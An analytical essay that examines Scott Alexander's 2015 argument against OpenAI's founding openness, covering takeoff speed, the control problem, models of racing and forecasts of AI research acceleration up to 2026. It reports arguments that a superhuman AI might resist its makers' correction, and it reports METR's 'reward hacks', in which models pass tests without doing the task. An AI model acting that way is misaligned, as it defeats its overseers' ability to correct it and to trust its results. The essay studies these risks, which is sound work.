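# "Should AI Be Open?": Scott Alexander's case against OpenAI's founding openness

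## What OpenAI promised in 2015 and how Alexander objected

Scott Alexander posted the essay *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 17 December 2015. Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist who writes about science, medicine and the future of technology. The essay responded to the founding of OpenAI, which had introduced itself six days earlier as a non-profit laboratory that would share its work with the world. Alexander thought this sharing could help bring about human extinction. His case depends on the possibilities that AI will go from weak to overwhelmingly strong very quickly and that a very strong AI will be hard to control.

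### The promise

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a research company with no need to earn a financial return. Its funders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had committed $1 billion, though the company expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Musk and Altman were co-chairs, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, directed the research. OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It also warned that human-level AI could do great damage if built or used incorrectly.

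That text does not commit anyone to publishing everything. Altman made a stronger promise in an interview that he and Musk gave to the technology journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes at length on Slate Star Codex. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, and that everyone would be able to use it, instead of just Google. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he added. People who adapted the work would not have to share their own versions.

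Musk explained that there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and one favouring a small number, and that OpenAI's founders thought many was probably better. Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, a villain who deliberately uses AI to do harm. Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman compared the situation to human society, where most people are good and together they contain the few who are not, and said that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. The founders' main fear, then, was concentration of power, in which one company, person or state alone holds advanced AI and dominates everyone else.

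OpenAI's page now gives the aim as AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and Alexander quoted the same words in 2015. The original announcement was probably more guarded. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and *Introducing OpenAI* (Durusau, 2015) both reproduced it on the day it came out, and in both the phrase ends "as is possible safely". The same ending appeared a day later in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). Three sources are unlikely to have made the same copying error, so OpenAI seems to have cut "safely" afterwards, perhaps before Alexander read the page. I doubt the word would have reassured him much.

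 The announcement set out no procedure for deciding which results were unsafe to release, and Altman's promise to Levy had no exception for safety.

### What the terms mean

When OpenAI proposed openness in 2015, it meant releasing research findings, algorithms and code so that anyone could use and build on them. Altman also used the software term "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of that term, now applies it to AI systems that anyone is free to use, study, modify and share for any purpose.

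A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. In the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, "open weights" means that people can download the weights and run the model themselves. They can also retrain it, even without the original data and training methods. An open-weight model may not be open source, because the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* also requires code and information about the training data. Downloadable weights became a central issue only after the 2015 dispute, which was about research and code.

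A hard takeoff, or fast takeoff, is a jump from weak to far superhuman AI that happens so quickly that people can hardly react. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander gives the example of an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and begun building a ring around the sun. In a slow takeoff, AI passes through human-level ability gradually enough for many comparable systems to exist and for people to adjust them along the way.

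The control problem is how to make a very capable AI do what its designers intend. Alexander illustrates it with Google Maps, which still occasionally directed drivers off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google could fix that error, but an AI more powerful than its makers might be able to stop them from fixing it.

### A bomb made from Model T parts

Alexander opens with H. G. Wells, whose 1914 novel *The World Set Free* foresaw atomic bombs. He imagines that some members of the elite took the idea seriously and feared that the first nation with the bomb, say America, would rule the world. In this scenario, they start their own Manhattan Project in 1920. They learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one country or coalition to corner the supply. This frightens them more, so they keep their physicists working until they have a bomb that needs no uranium.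 Anyone who understands the principles can build one from the parts of a Model T engine.

However, unless the builder gets it exactly right, the bomb usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The elites still declare victory, since no country can now monopolise atomic weapons. They send instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

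Alexander doesn't say what each part of the story represents, but most of the parts are clear. The elites are OpenAI's founders, and the nation with the only bomb is a company with the only advanced AI. Uranium stands for whatever scarce resource would let one owner shut out everyone else. Posting the instructions represents publishing the research. Nobody in the story means any harm, and the explosion on the workbench represents a failure of control.

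The fable unfairly favors Alexander's argument in one respect. Ordinary people could get a Model T engine, whereas the careless developer later in the essay has a supercomputer. If advanced AI needs hardware that few can afford, publication would help a few rich rivals, not every household. On Alexander's assumptions, one reckless rival would still be enough to cause disaster, but avoiding it would require far fewer people to be careful.

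### From Dr. Evil to Dr. Amoral

Alexander objects that everyone in the Levy interview talks about who will "use" a superhuman AI, as if it were an ordinary appliance. He writes on Slate Star Codex that if Dr. Evil really were using one, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would at least have it under control. He thinks that is more than anyone has a right to expect.

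Alexander therefore replaces Dr. Evil with two other characters, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, who are racing to build AI. He associates this approach with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he will test and adjust his own until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and only wants to finish first. If he wins, the world gets an AI with no concern for humans.

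In a fair race, Dr. Amoral wins because he skips the years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good, making the race unfair. Dr. Good's team would then have a lead, the time or capability by which the front-runner is ahead of the next developer, and could use it for testing. If Dr. Good publishes as he goes, he has no lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on.

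This is also why Altman's reply to Levy doesn't answer the objection. Altman relied on a well-meaning majority to contain a few bad actors. In the race Alexander describes, the majority may never get the chance, because the most careless person is the first to exploit each published advance and so sets the pace for everyone.

### The argument in five premises

Alexander does not number his steps, but they come apart fairly cleanly:

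1. Unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI.
2. Publication gives the careless developer the careful one's results before the careful one has finished testing.
3. A hard takeoff leaves no time to correct mistakes. This is conditional: it matters only if a hard takeoff happens.
4. Control needs long testing beforehand. This is conditional too: it holds only if powerful AI is hard to control.
5. The benefits of openness do not outweigh the resulting risk. This depends on how likely the conditions in 3 and 4 are, and on how bad it would be for one owner to hold advanced AI.

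Alexander concludes that developers should not make advanced AI research open to all. Sutskever accepted much of the conditional reasoning behind this in a private email that Willison (2024) reproduces.

The first premise depends partly on the fourth, because Dr. Good would lose only a few weeks if control took a few weeks of checking. The second premise is vaguer than it looks, because Alexander refers variously to AI "findings", "plans" and a finished "program". The difference matters because a rival with the necessary hardware could run a downloaded program the same afternoon, but one who had only read a paper would still have to build something.

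Alexander gives reasons for expecting a hard takeoff, chiefly the short evolutionary distance between early humans and modern ones. He grants that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. If takeoff is fast and the AI stays obedient, he thinks Dr. Evil becomes a real danger again, which is another reason to withhold research. He says much less about a slow takeoff in which control stays difficult. He expects that gradual progress would let people "tweak and fine-tune" many AIs until they cooperate, and doesn't consider that this might fail.

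Alexander spends most of his discussion of the fifth premise asking what exactly the founders feared. If they feared one company dominating a necessary product, he replies that Microsoft did this with Windows, and Apple and Google still outcompeted it. If they feared inequality, he notes that software costs almost nothing to copy. He adds that governments can break up monopolies and regulate abuses, and that an AI able to defeat the US military before the government noticed would be a case of hard takeoff. He even considers Google secretly taking over the world. He would prefer constitutional government, but he thinks rule by Google co-founder Larry Page would be far less bad than the likely destruction of the human race.

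One can write the trade-off as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that takeoff is hard and control difficult, *L* the expected loss that openness adds in that case, and *B* the expected benefit of openness in all other cases. Openness is then a bad bet when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If *L* were, for illustration, a thousand times *B*, openness would be the worse choice once *p* exceeded about one in a thousand. So if Alexander is right about the size of *B*, he doesn't need to show that a hard takeoff is likely. But the probability matters a great deal to someone who puts *B* much higher because they think a single owner of advanced AI could impose a permanent tyranny.

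### "An act of desperation"

In the last part of the essay, Alexander asks why Musk, Altman and Thiel would support OpenAI's open approach. They were, as far as he could tell, well informed about AI risk, and several people involved had read Bostrom. He hoped first that they knew something he didn't, and second that they had made a simple mistake and would correct it.

He feared a third explanation. Unnamed people in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up and that several Dr. Amorals were moving faster than expected. A careful developer might no longer be able to keep up while staying careful. In that light, OpenAI looked to him "more like an act of desperation", a gamble by a Dr. Good who needed help from academics and open-source programmers to get ahead at all. He hoped its leaders would take safety research seriously and have some way of deciding which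 results not to share too quickly.

This suspicion rests on only a few private conversations, but it complicates Alexander's argument. Premise 2 assumes that Dr. Good is ahead and has results worth taking. If the Dr. Amorals were already ahead in 2015, Dr. Good had less of a lead to give away, and openness might have been a sensible way to recruit allies. Alexander more or less concedes this when he says he won't question the strategy of people better informed than he is.

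### Two wordings

Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) exists in two versions, and he states his objection more firmly in one than in the other. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosts a copy dated 17 December 2015. In that copy, he says openness would help in a world where AI progress is slow and control is easy. He then writes, "Unfortunately, I think we live in a different world", one where AI becomes superhuman very quickly and is very difficult to control without preparation. In the current Slate Star Codex version, he only asks "what if" progress is not slow and control is not easy.

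The assertive wording is almost certainly the earlier one. It also appears in an excerpt on another blog, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), dated 26 December 2015. Alexander must have edited the post after its first commenter read it, because that comment quotes a sentence beginning "Wells' thesis was" that is in the institute's copy but no longer in the post. The order of the two wordings is still an inference, because the "what if" version has no date of its own and the comment quotes a different sentence.

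Most of the other differences also make the present text milder than the institute's copy. In the copy, Alexander reports that most people thinking about AI risk see a very good chance that powerful AIs won't be usable at all, and he is "terrified" by the state of the race. The present text lacks the first claim, and he is only "scared". But one difference makes the present text stronger. In the copy, a hard takeoff makes OpenAI's strategy look "a lot more problematic", while in the present text the strategy "stops being useful".

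If the order of the versions is right, Alexander became less definite about which scenario we face and more definite about what would follow from a hard takeoff. A reader could reject the earlier version by doubting his forecast, but to reject the later one they would have to argue either that the dangerous case is very improbable or that openness prevents something nearly as bad.

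## Hard takeoff and control: the two conditions the argument rests on

Alexander's warning about openness is most serious if AI improves suddenly and is hard to control. On Slate Star Codex, he discusses each condition in a few paragraphs and refers readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the rest. By late 2026, AI had reached one of the achievements he used to illustrate a hard takeoff, but it did so over years and in public view, with many intermediate systems.

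### Why Alexander expected a hard takeoff

Alexander starts from evolution. He says the step from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears took twenty million years, while the step from spears to nuclear weapons took only a few tens of thousands. He infers that nearly all the differences in intelligence that matter in practice lie within a narrow range, which an AI could cross almost instantly.

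The second interval is a poor measure of brains, though. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so people who carried spears a few tens of thousands of years ago had brains much like ours. They mainly lacked the knowledge later generations built up. An AI could absorb that knowledge quickly by reading, but reading would take it only about as far as humans have already got. Alexander could instead cite the earlier step from apes to creatures able to accumulate knowledge at all. That is a better argument, but that step took millions of years of evolution.

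He then proposes a "zoological IQ", based on how much evolutionary work each level of intelligence required. Nematode worms score 1, cows 90, chimps 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. On this scale, *Homo erectus*, which lions often ate, is only a tenth of a point below modern humans, who pass laws to protect lions.

This scale supports a weaker claim than Alexander needs. If AI research moved up it at a steady speed and took sixty years to get from worm to cow, the ten points from cow to human would take between six and seven more years. Only the final tenth of a point would take less than a month. Steady progress could therefore pass through the human range very suddenly, but it would not take AI from the level of a cow on 1 January to that of a mathematician by 1 February.

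The numbers are also invented, and better ones may not exist. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way degrees Celsius do, so one more point need not mean the same improvement each time. Whether progress looks sudden can therefore depend on the scale. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans looks tiny when Alexander counts evolutionary work and enormous when he counts what each species can do.

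Alexander's scenario of AI going from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month depends on his third reason. He guesses that the hard engineering ends at around cow level. After that, reaching human intelligence would take one line of code that sets the number of simulated neurons to a hundred billion, and reaching superintelligence would take adding another zero. He points out that selective breeding would make people cleverer without anyone inventing a new part of the brain, and that the width of the birth canal limits the size of human heads, a limit computers don't have.

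This is his strongest reason, and developers have since gained a great deal by making networks larger. But the increase in size has not produced the leap he described. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed several training runs much bigger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and a large expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. He found that progress on software tasks was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

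### Early replies about pace

Three months after the essay appeared, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He reasoned that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and that to win the race it would already have to use them fairly efficiently. That would leave little room for either hardware or efficiency to grow explosively. He added that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing power, and that gaining knowledge takes time because it requires interacting with the world.

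Hibbard also responded to Alexander's point about the extra zero. Across a ten-thousand-fold range of mammal brain sizes, the network distance between neurons stays at about 2.6 steps, because neurons in bigger brains have more connections. If neurons connected at random, a brain with ten times as many neurons would need about 2.4 times as many connections per neuron to keep that distance constant, or about 24 times as many in total. On this model, the extra zero is considerably more expensive than it appears, though a rich enough developer could still afford it.

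The weak point is Hibbard's assumption about efficiency. The winner of a race only has to be more efficient than its rivals, and all of the competitors, including the winner, may be wasting most of their hardware. An AI able to find that waste could improve quickly without new chips.

Hibbard also disagreed with Alexander that a slow takeoff would produce many roughly equal AIs. He expected the first systems to earn money that would pay for more intelligence, which would earn more money. He thought a few large AIs would shape the world, and he wanted openness mainly so that the public could oversee them. He also thought the amount of hardware these AIs would need would make secret projects easy for governments to detect.

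Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, took a position between the two in December 2015. He accepted that a chimp-level AI could soon surpass humans, but he saw the field advancing incrementally rather than through sudden breakthroughs. These views are compatible because even incremental research will get from chimp to human level quickly if the distance is short.

### Why control might be hard

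Alexander's argument about control begins with the common complaint that computers do what people tell them to do instead of what people mean. Google Maps still failed this way, even though its task was simple and tens of millions of people tested it every day. The tasks people would give a powerful AI are much harder to specify.

Alexander argues that a clever AI would not correct such a mistake in itself. It might well work out that its makers had meant something else, but knowing this would not change its goals, just as people who learn what evolution "intended" their desires for do not give up those desires. An AI might even resist correction. Alexander imagines aliens who announce that they created us, that we were supposed to eat our children, and that we should line up to receive the missing gene. We would fight them, and he thinks a more goal-directed machine would fight harder.

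The comparison assumes that the AI already has a settled goal and acts to protect it. Alexander acknowledges that a chess program doesn't resist its programmers, and the extent to which more general systems develop such goals depends on how people build and train them. The more modest claim, that machines satisfy an instruction without doing what was intended, doesn't need this assumption and still holds. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has to search its test results for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Human reviewers then rescore the runs.

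Alexander's last step is that developers can safely experiment on a cow-level AI, but its good behaviour is weak evidence about a superhuman AI, which has many more ways to cause trouble. He attributes this problem to speed, because if AI moves quickly from cow-level to superhuman, developers have nothing in between to test. If progress is slow, the results of each round of tests need to apply only to the next, slightly stronger model.

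That may be why he worries so little about control in a slow takeoff. But his other two reasons do not depend on speed. An AI that improves over twenty years can still have the wrong goal and resist correction. Gradual testing helps only if faults show up while the AI is too weak to hide or defend them.

### Four combinations of speed and control

Alexander's trade-off contrasts a fast takeoff in which AI is hard to control with a slow takeoff in which it is easy to control. Speed and difficulty of control can vary separately, so a fast takeoff with easy control and a slow takeoff with hard control are also possible.

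| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | *Gain:* many people have comparable AIs, so no single owner can dominate. *Loss:* bad actors have AI too, though others can counter them. | *Gain:* outsiders can find and study faults while AI is still fairly weak. *Loss:* faulty systems multiply, and nobody can recall them. |
| **Hard takeoff** | *Gain:* rivals might catch up with a sole owner, if they have time. *Loss:* Dr. Evil gets a weapon that obeys him. | *Gain:* almost none, because nobody stays in charge of any AI. *Loss:* the time for testing that might have prevented a catastrophe. |

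Alexander is probably too quick to conclude that a fast takeoff with easy control counts against openness. An obedient AI that can defeat an army overnight is dangerous in anyone's hands, so this scenario also gives us the most reason to fear a sole owner.

Openness also has advantages in a slow takeoff with hard control, the case Alexander says least about. More people can examine a system, and its early failures are likely to be small enough to learn from. The serious drawback is that anyone who doesn't care about the system's faults can copy it, faults included. Which effect is larger depends on whether people learn to repair AI faster than it becomes dangerous, and Alexander's essay offers no way to estimate that.

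This neglected case looks a good deal like the world of 2026, at least so far.

### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

Alexander's example of a cow that proves the Riemann hypothesis within a month can be used to test whether a hard takeoff has happened. He may have borrowed the problem from Bostrom, whose book imagines an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis.

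On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he said he had found "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes the statement from his website. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

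AI was already far beyond the cow a month before the announcement. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, traces the half-year leading up to it. In May an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a moderately famous problem in geometry. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once. Nor has anyone started building a ring around the sun, so this was not a hard takeoff by Alexander's own test.

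It was still faster than well-informed people expected, even after years of visible progress. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year.

People also disagree about what the proof indicates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models able to solve the hardest problems might struggle to plan a wedding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, provides some support for Williams's view. Hong tested six models on actual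 tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Alexander could use the proof as a sign of general power because he pictured one intelligence improving at everything together, but the abilities of existing models are much more uneven.

### How quickly tasks have lengthened

METR measures the pace less anecdotally, using a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

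At that rate the horizon grows by about a fifth each month and tenfold each year. That is extremely fast compared with most technologies, but slow enough for developers to release and examine a whole series of models between one level of ability and the next, which they could not do in the month Alexander describes.

The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The units are also a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

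The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Work inside companies is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

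The pace of AI development in 2026 fits the slow row of the table, if "slow" can include tenfold growth in a year. Several companies have comparable models and can adjust them. There is less evidence about control, because models are still weak enough for their makers to correct. The reward hacks show that faults have persisted despite a great deal of tweaking, but not what a superhuman system would do.

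### If AI takes over AI research

AI progress may not stay gradual. The Riemann proof and most of METR's trend come from a period when people did most of the AI research. If AI does that research, each improvement can speed up the next. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which this compresses many years of progress into months.

Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up further research. Suppose, as a simplification, that each improvement leads to enough extra research to produce another one *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, a 10% improvement leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of about 20%. If *r* is above 1, the gains keep getting larger until something else limits them.

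The doubling time has been getting shorter, as it would early in a runaway. Greenblatt estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110. But the task sets differ, and a better training method could produce the same pattern without any feedback.

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

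A small experiment supports part of the claim. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to speed up a training program with help from either a newer or an older Anthropic model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment covered only one task with an easily measured result, and much research is harder to score.

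Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from the Anthropic assessment that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They also think companies are not on track to make such an AI researcher safe. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November, which is a reason both to take the news seriously and to be wary of the model's next forecast.

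Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that automated research now looks closer but is less sure that it will lead to runaway progress. He divides the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. The first link looks much stronger to him than before. The second is the most likely to fail, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. The speed of progress roughly doubled without any acceleration in the growth of computing power, which counts against Hibbard's claim that efficiency had little room to improve. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and Davidson thinks the question "could go either way".

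Naam's figures are the best reason to expect a slower takeoff. If AI can reliably finish only short pieces of real research, people will remain the bottleneck for some time. But his comparison uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

Even the forecasters who expect a runaway think it would start from AI that already does expert research, rather than from the cow-level AI in Alexander's example. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Davidson in which reaching superintelligence from there takes around a year. People would have more warning than in Alexander's example and far more advanced systems to test, but perhaps not enough time to act on what they learned. Openness is harder to justify under that forecast than the slow row of the table suggests, because a developer who publishes while progress is gradual cannot take the work back if progress speeds up.

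## Does sharing help the least careful developer, and is a single owner worse?

Publication can do harm even if AI improves gradually, because it may give a capable system to someone who won't wait for tests. Alexander warns that the "most careless person in the world" would then set the speed of AI research. Withholding research could leave one owner with the only advanced AI, but he thinks that danger is much smaller.

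### Many holders with small risks

Suppose several developers hold a system that is unsafe to launch, and each independently has a 1% chance of launching it anyway. With *N* developers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^*N*.

That is about 10% for ten developers and 63% for a hundred.

Real developers read the same research and face many of the same pressures, so they will tend to launch or hold back together rather than choose independently. If they always made the same choice, the risk would stay at 1% however many there were. But if they did launch, they would all launch at once, and there would be no well-meaning majority of the kind Altman describes.

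Differences between developers raise the risk, even when the average chance of launching stays the same. If one of a hundred developers is certain to launch and the rest never would, the average chance is still 1%, but a launch is certain. Alexander's Dr. Amoral is roughly the developer who is certain to launch.

*N* should count only people who can use what they read. Basium, a commenter on Alexander's post, argued that lone developers lacked data, not algorithms or code. Hibbard's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* defends openness on similar grounds, arguing that bad actors would still need data about the world and that gathering it would expose them. This defence helps against bad actors who are hiding, but much less against a well-funded company that already has the data and sees no reason to hide.

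### How a small lead erodes safety

The 1% can also change, because a developer who expects to lose may take a bigger risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

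A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader must therefore keep its safety at or below Δ/*e* (capped at 1), or the runner-up will gain by overtaking it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, this limits the leader's safety to 0.3, as a rival who took no precautions would, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

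Averaging over all possible leads gives these risks of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, full enmity | 42% | 67% |
| µ = 0.5, full enmity | 83% | 92% |
| µ = 2, half enmity | 23% | 45% |

The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, and they do not equate openness with a small µ. Linking the two is an interpretation, based on the idea that if every team reads the same research, their capabilities should bunch together and the average lead, µ/(*n* + 1), should shrink. Publication may also let in teams that could not have started alone, and both changes support Alexander's argument.

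Sharing could also reduce risk by lowering enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust. In the table, five teams at half enmity run about the same risk as two at full enmity, so if sharing halved enmity, it could in principle offset the risk from three extra competitors. Nobody knows whether it would reduce enmity by anything close to that much.

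The model also gives a reason to be careful about publishing progress reports. With two teams, µ = 2 and full enmity, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 42% if every team knows the capabilities of all teams.

### What a lead is for

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) raises one main objection to sharing code and science, which is that a close race takes away two options. The first is pausing to do control work that may be possible only after the rest of the AI is finished. Bostrom imagines that this work takes six months. A developer whose rivals are three months behind cannot stop for that long without losing the lead, and in a large enough group of developers, somebody will probably go ahead without safeguards. The second option is accepting a safe AI that performs worse, perhaps one that runs a hundred times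 more slowly. A developer well ahead of its rivals could use such an AI until it found a better method.

Bostrom points out that if advanced AI is still far off, today's findings will have spread anyway by the final stage of development. On that view, OpenAI's early papers probably did little to make a race closer a decade later. A developer could share its early work and stop later, but its openness would then be a poor guarantee against monopoly, because everyone would know that it could stop sharing when sharing mattered most.

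Openness might also improve safety work by letting outsiders correct developers' bias. Developers get frequent, objective feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so Bostrom thinks they can fool themselves more easily about its safety than about its abilities.

Daniel, a commenter, suggested a related benefit of openness. If OpenAI found that even rat-level AI was full of unexpected bugs, publishing the results would justify regulating the whole field. Alexander replied that some faults appear only at human level. His example was evolution, which gave animals an urge to have sex that reliably produced offspring until one species was clever enough to invent contraceptives. Another reader, Dirdle, feared that every bug fixed in a weak AI would look like a victory and make people complacent. Ryan expected the opposite. He thought the first failure to make the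 news would turn the public against anything less than near certainty that AI was safe.

Daniel's argument is a good one for publishing test results, but a developer can do that without publishing the system that failed the tests. Bostrom considers openness about risks and safety techniques clearly good as long as it does not reveal too much else.

### When publication slows the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the Texas A&M economist Li Gan comes to a very different conclusion about capability research. In his model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every laboratory.

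Gan models three laboratories as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending lengthens the time to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. Gan assumes the 75% figure, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the difference between the two cases is more informative than the individual figures.

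The laboratories race because each one gets all the commercial benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. If all of them publish every capability finding immediately, none can get ahead, and capability research loses almost all its commercial value. Each laboratory's work also changes the shared arrival date and the shared danger in the same proportion, so the laboratory weighs them as the whole industry would. Openness therefore protects the laboratories by slowing them to the coordinated pace, at which they spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research.

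Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. OpenAI's 2015 plan fell even further short, since it committed one laboratory to sharing while its competitors could keep their own work private.

The model also assumes that every laboratory cares about the catastrophe, but Dr. Amoral does not. Suppose one of the three ignores the danger and spends 95% of its computing power on research, the most the model allows. Even if the other two stop their research, the average is about 32%. In Gan's figures, the risk is 66% when the average is 25% and 75% when it is 50%, so one such laboratory would undo most of the benefit.

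Gan differs from Armstrong's group mainly over what a competitor can gain by being careless. In Gan's open-source case, any advance reaches everybody at once, and safety effort is fixed. In the Armstrong group's older model, a team can always move ahead by cutting safety, and publishing research doesn't make its rivals equally willing to do so. Alexander's Dr. Amoral wins this way, by launching first. Gan's result would apply only if launching early brought no advantage.

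### Rivals with and without sharing

A race can start without openness. A 2017 essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argues that founding a second strong laboratory was dangerous in itself. DeepMind, the London company then widely seen as the leader, had enough of a lead to check its work if it came close to something dangerous. Once OpenAI was a credible competitor, both had reason to hurry, because each trusted itself more than the other. Sharing results then made it easier for less careful competitors to join the race.

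In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut safety. With µ = 2 and full enmity, adding a second team raises the risk from zero to 42%, and the next three together add only another 25 percentage points. If that is roughly right, OpenAI's founding did more harm than its publishing. But this assumes that DeepMind would have used its lead well, and OpenAI's founders were not willing to rely on that.

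Releases may even discourage competitors. On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware (quoted from the Musk v. Altman lawsuit in Willison, 2026). He wanted to do it before Stability (a rival AI company) or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

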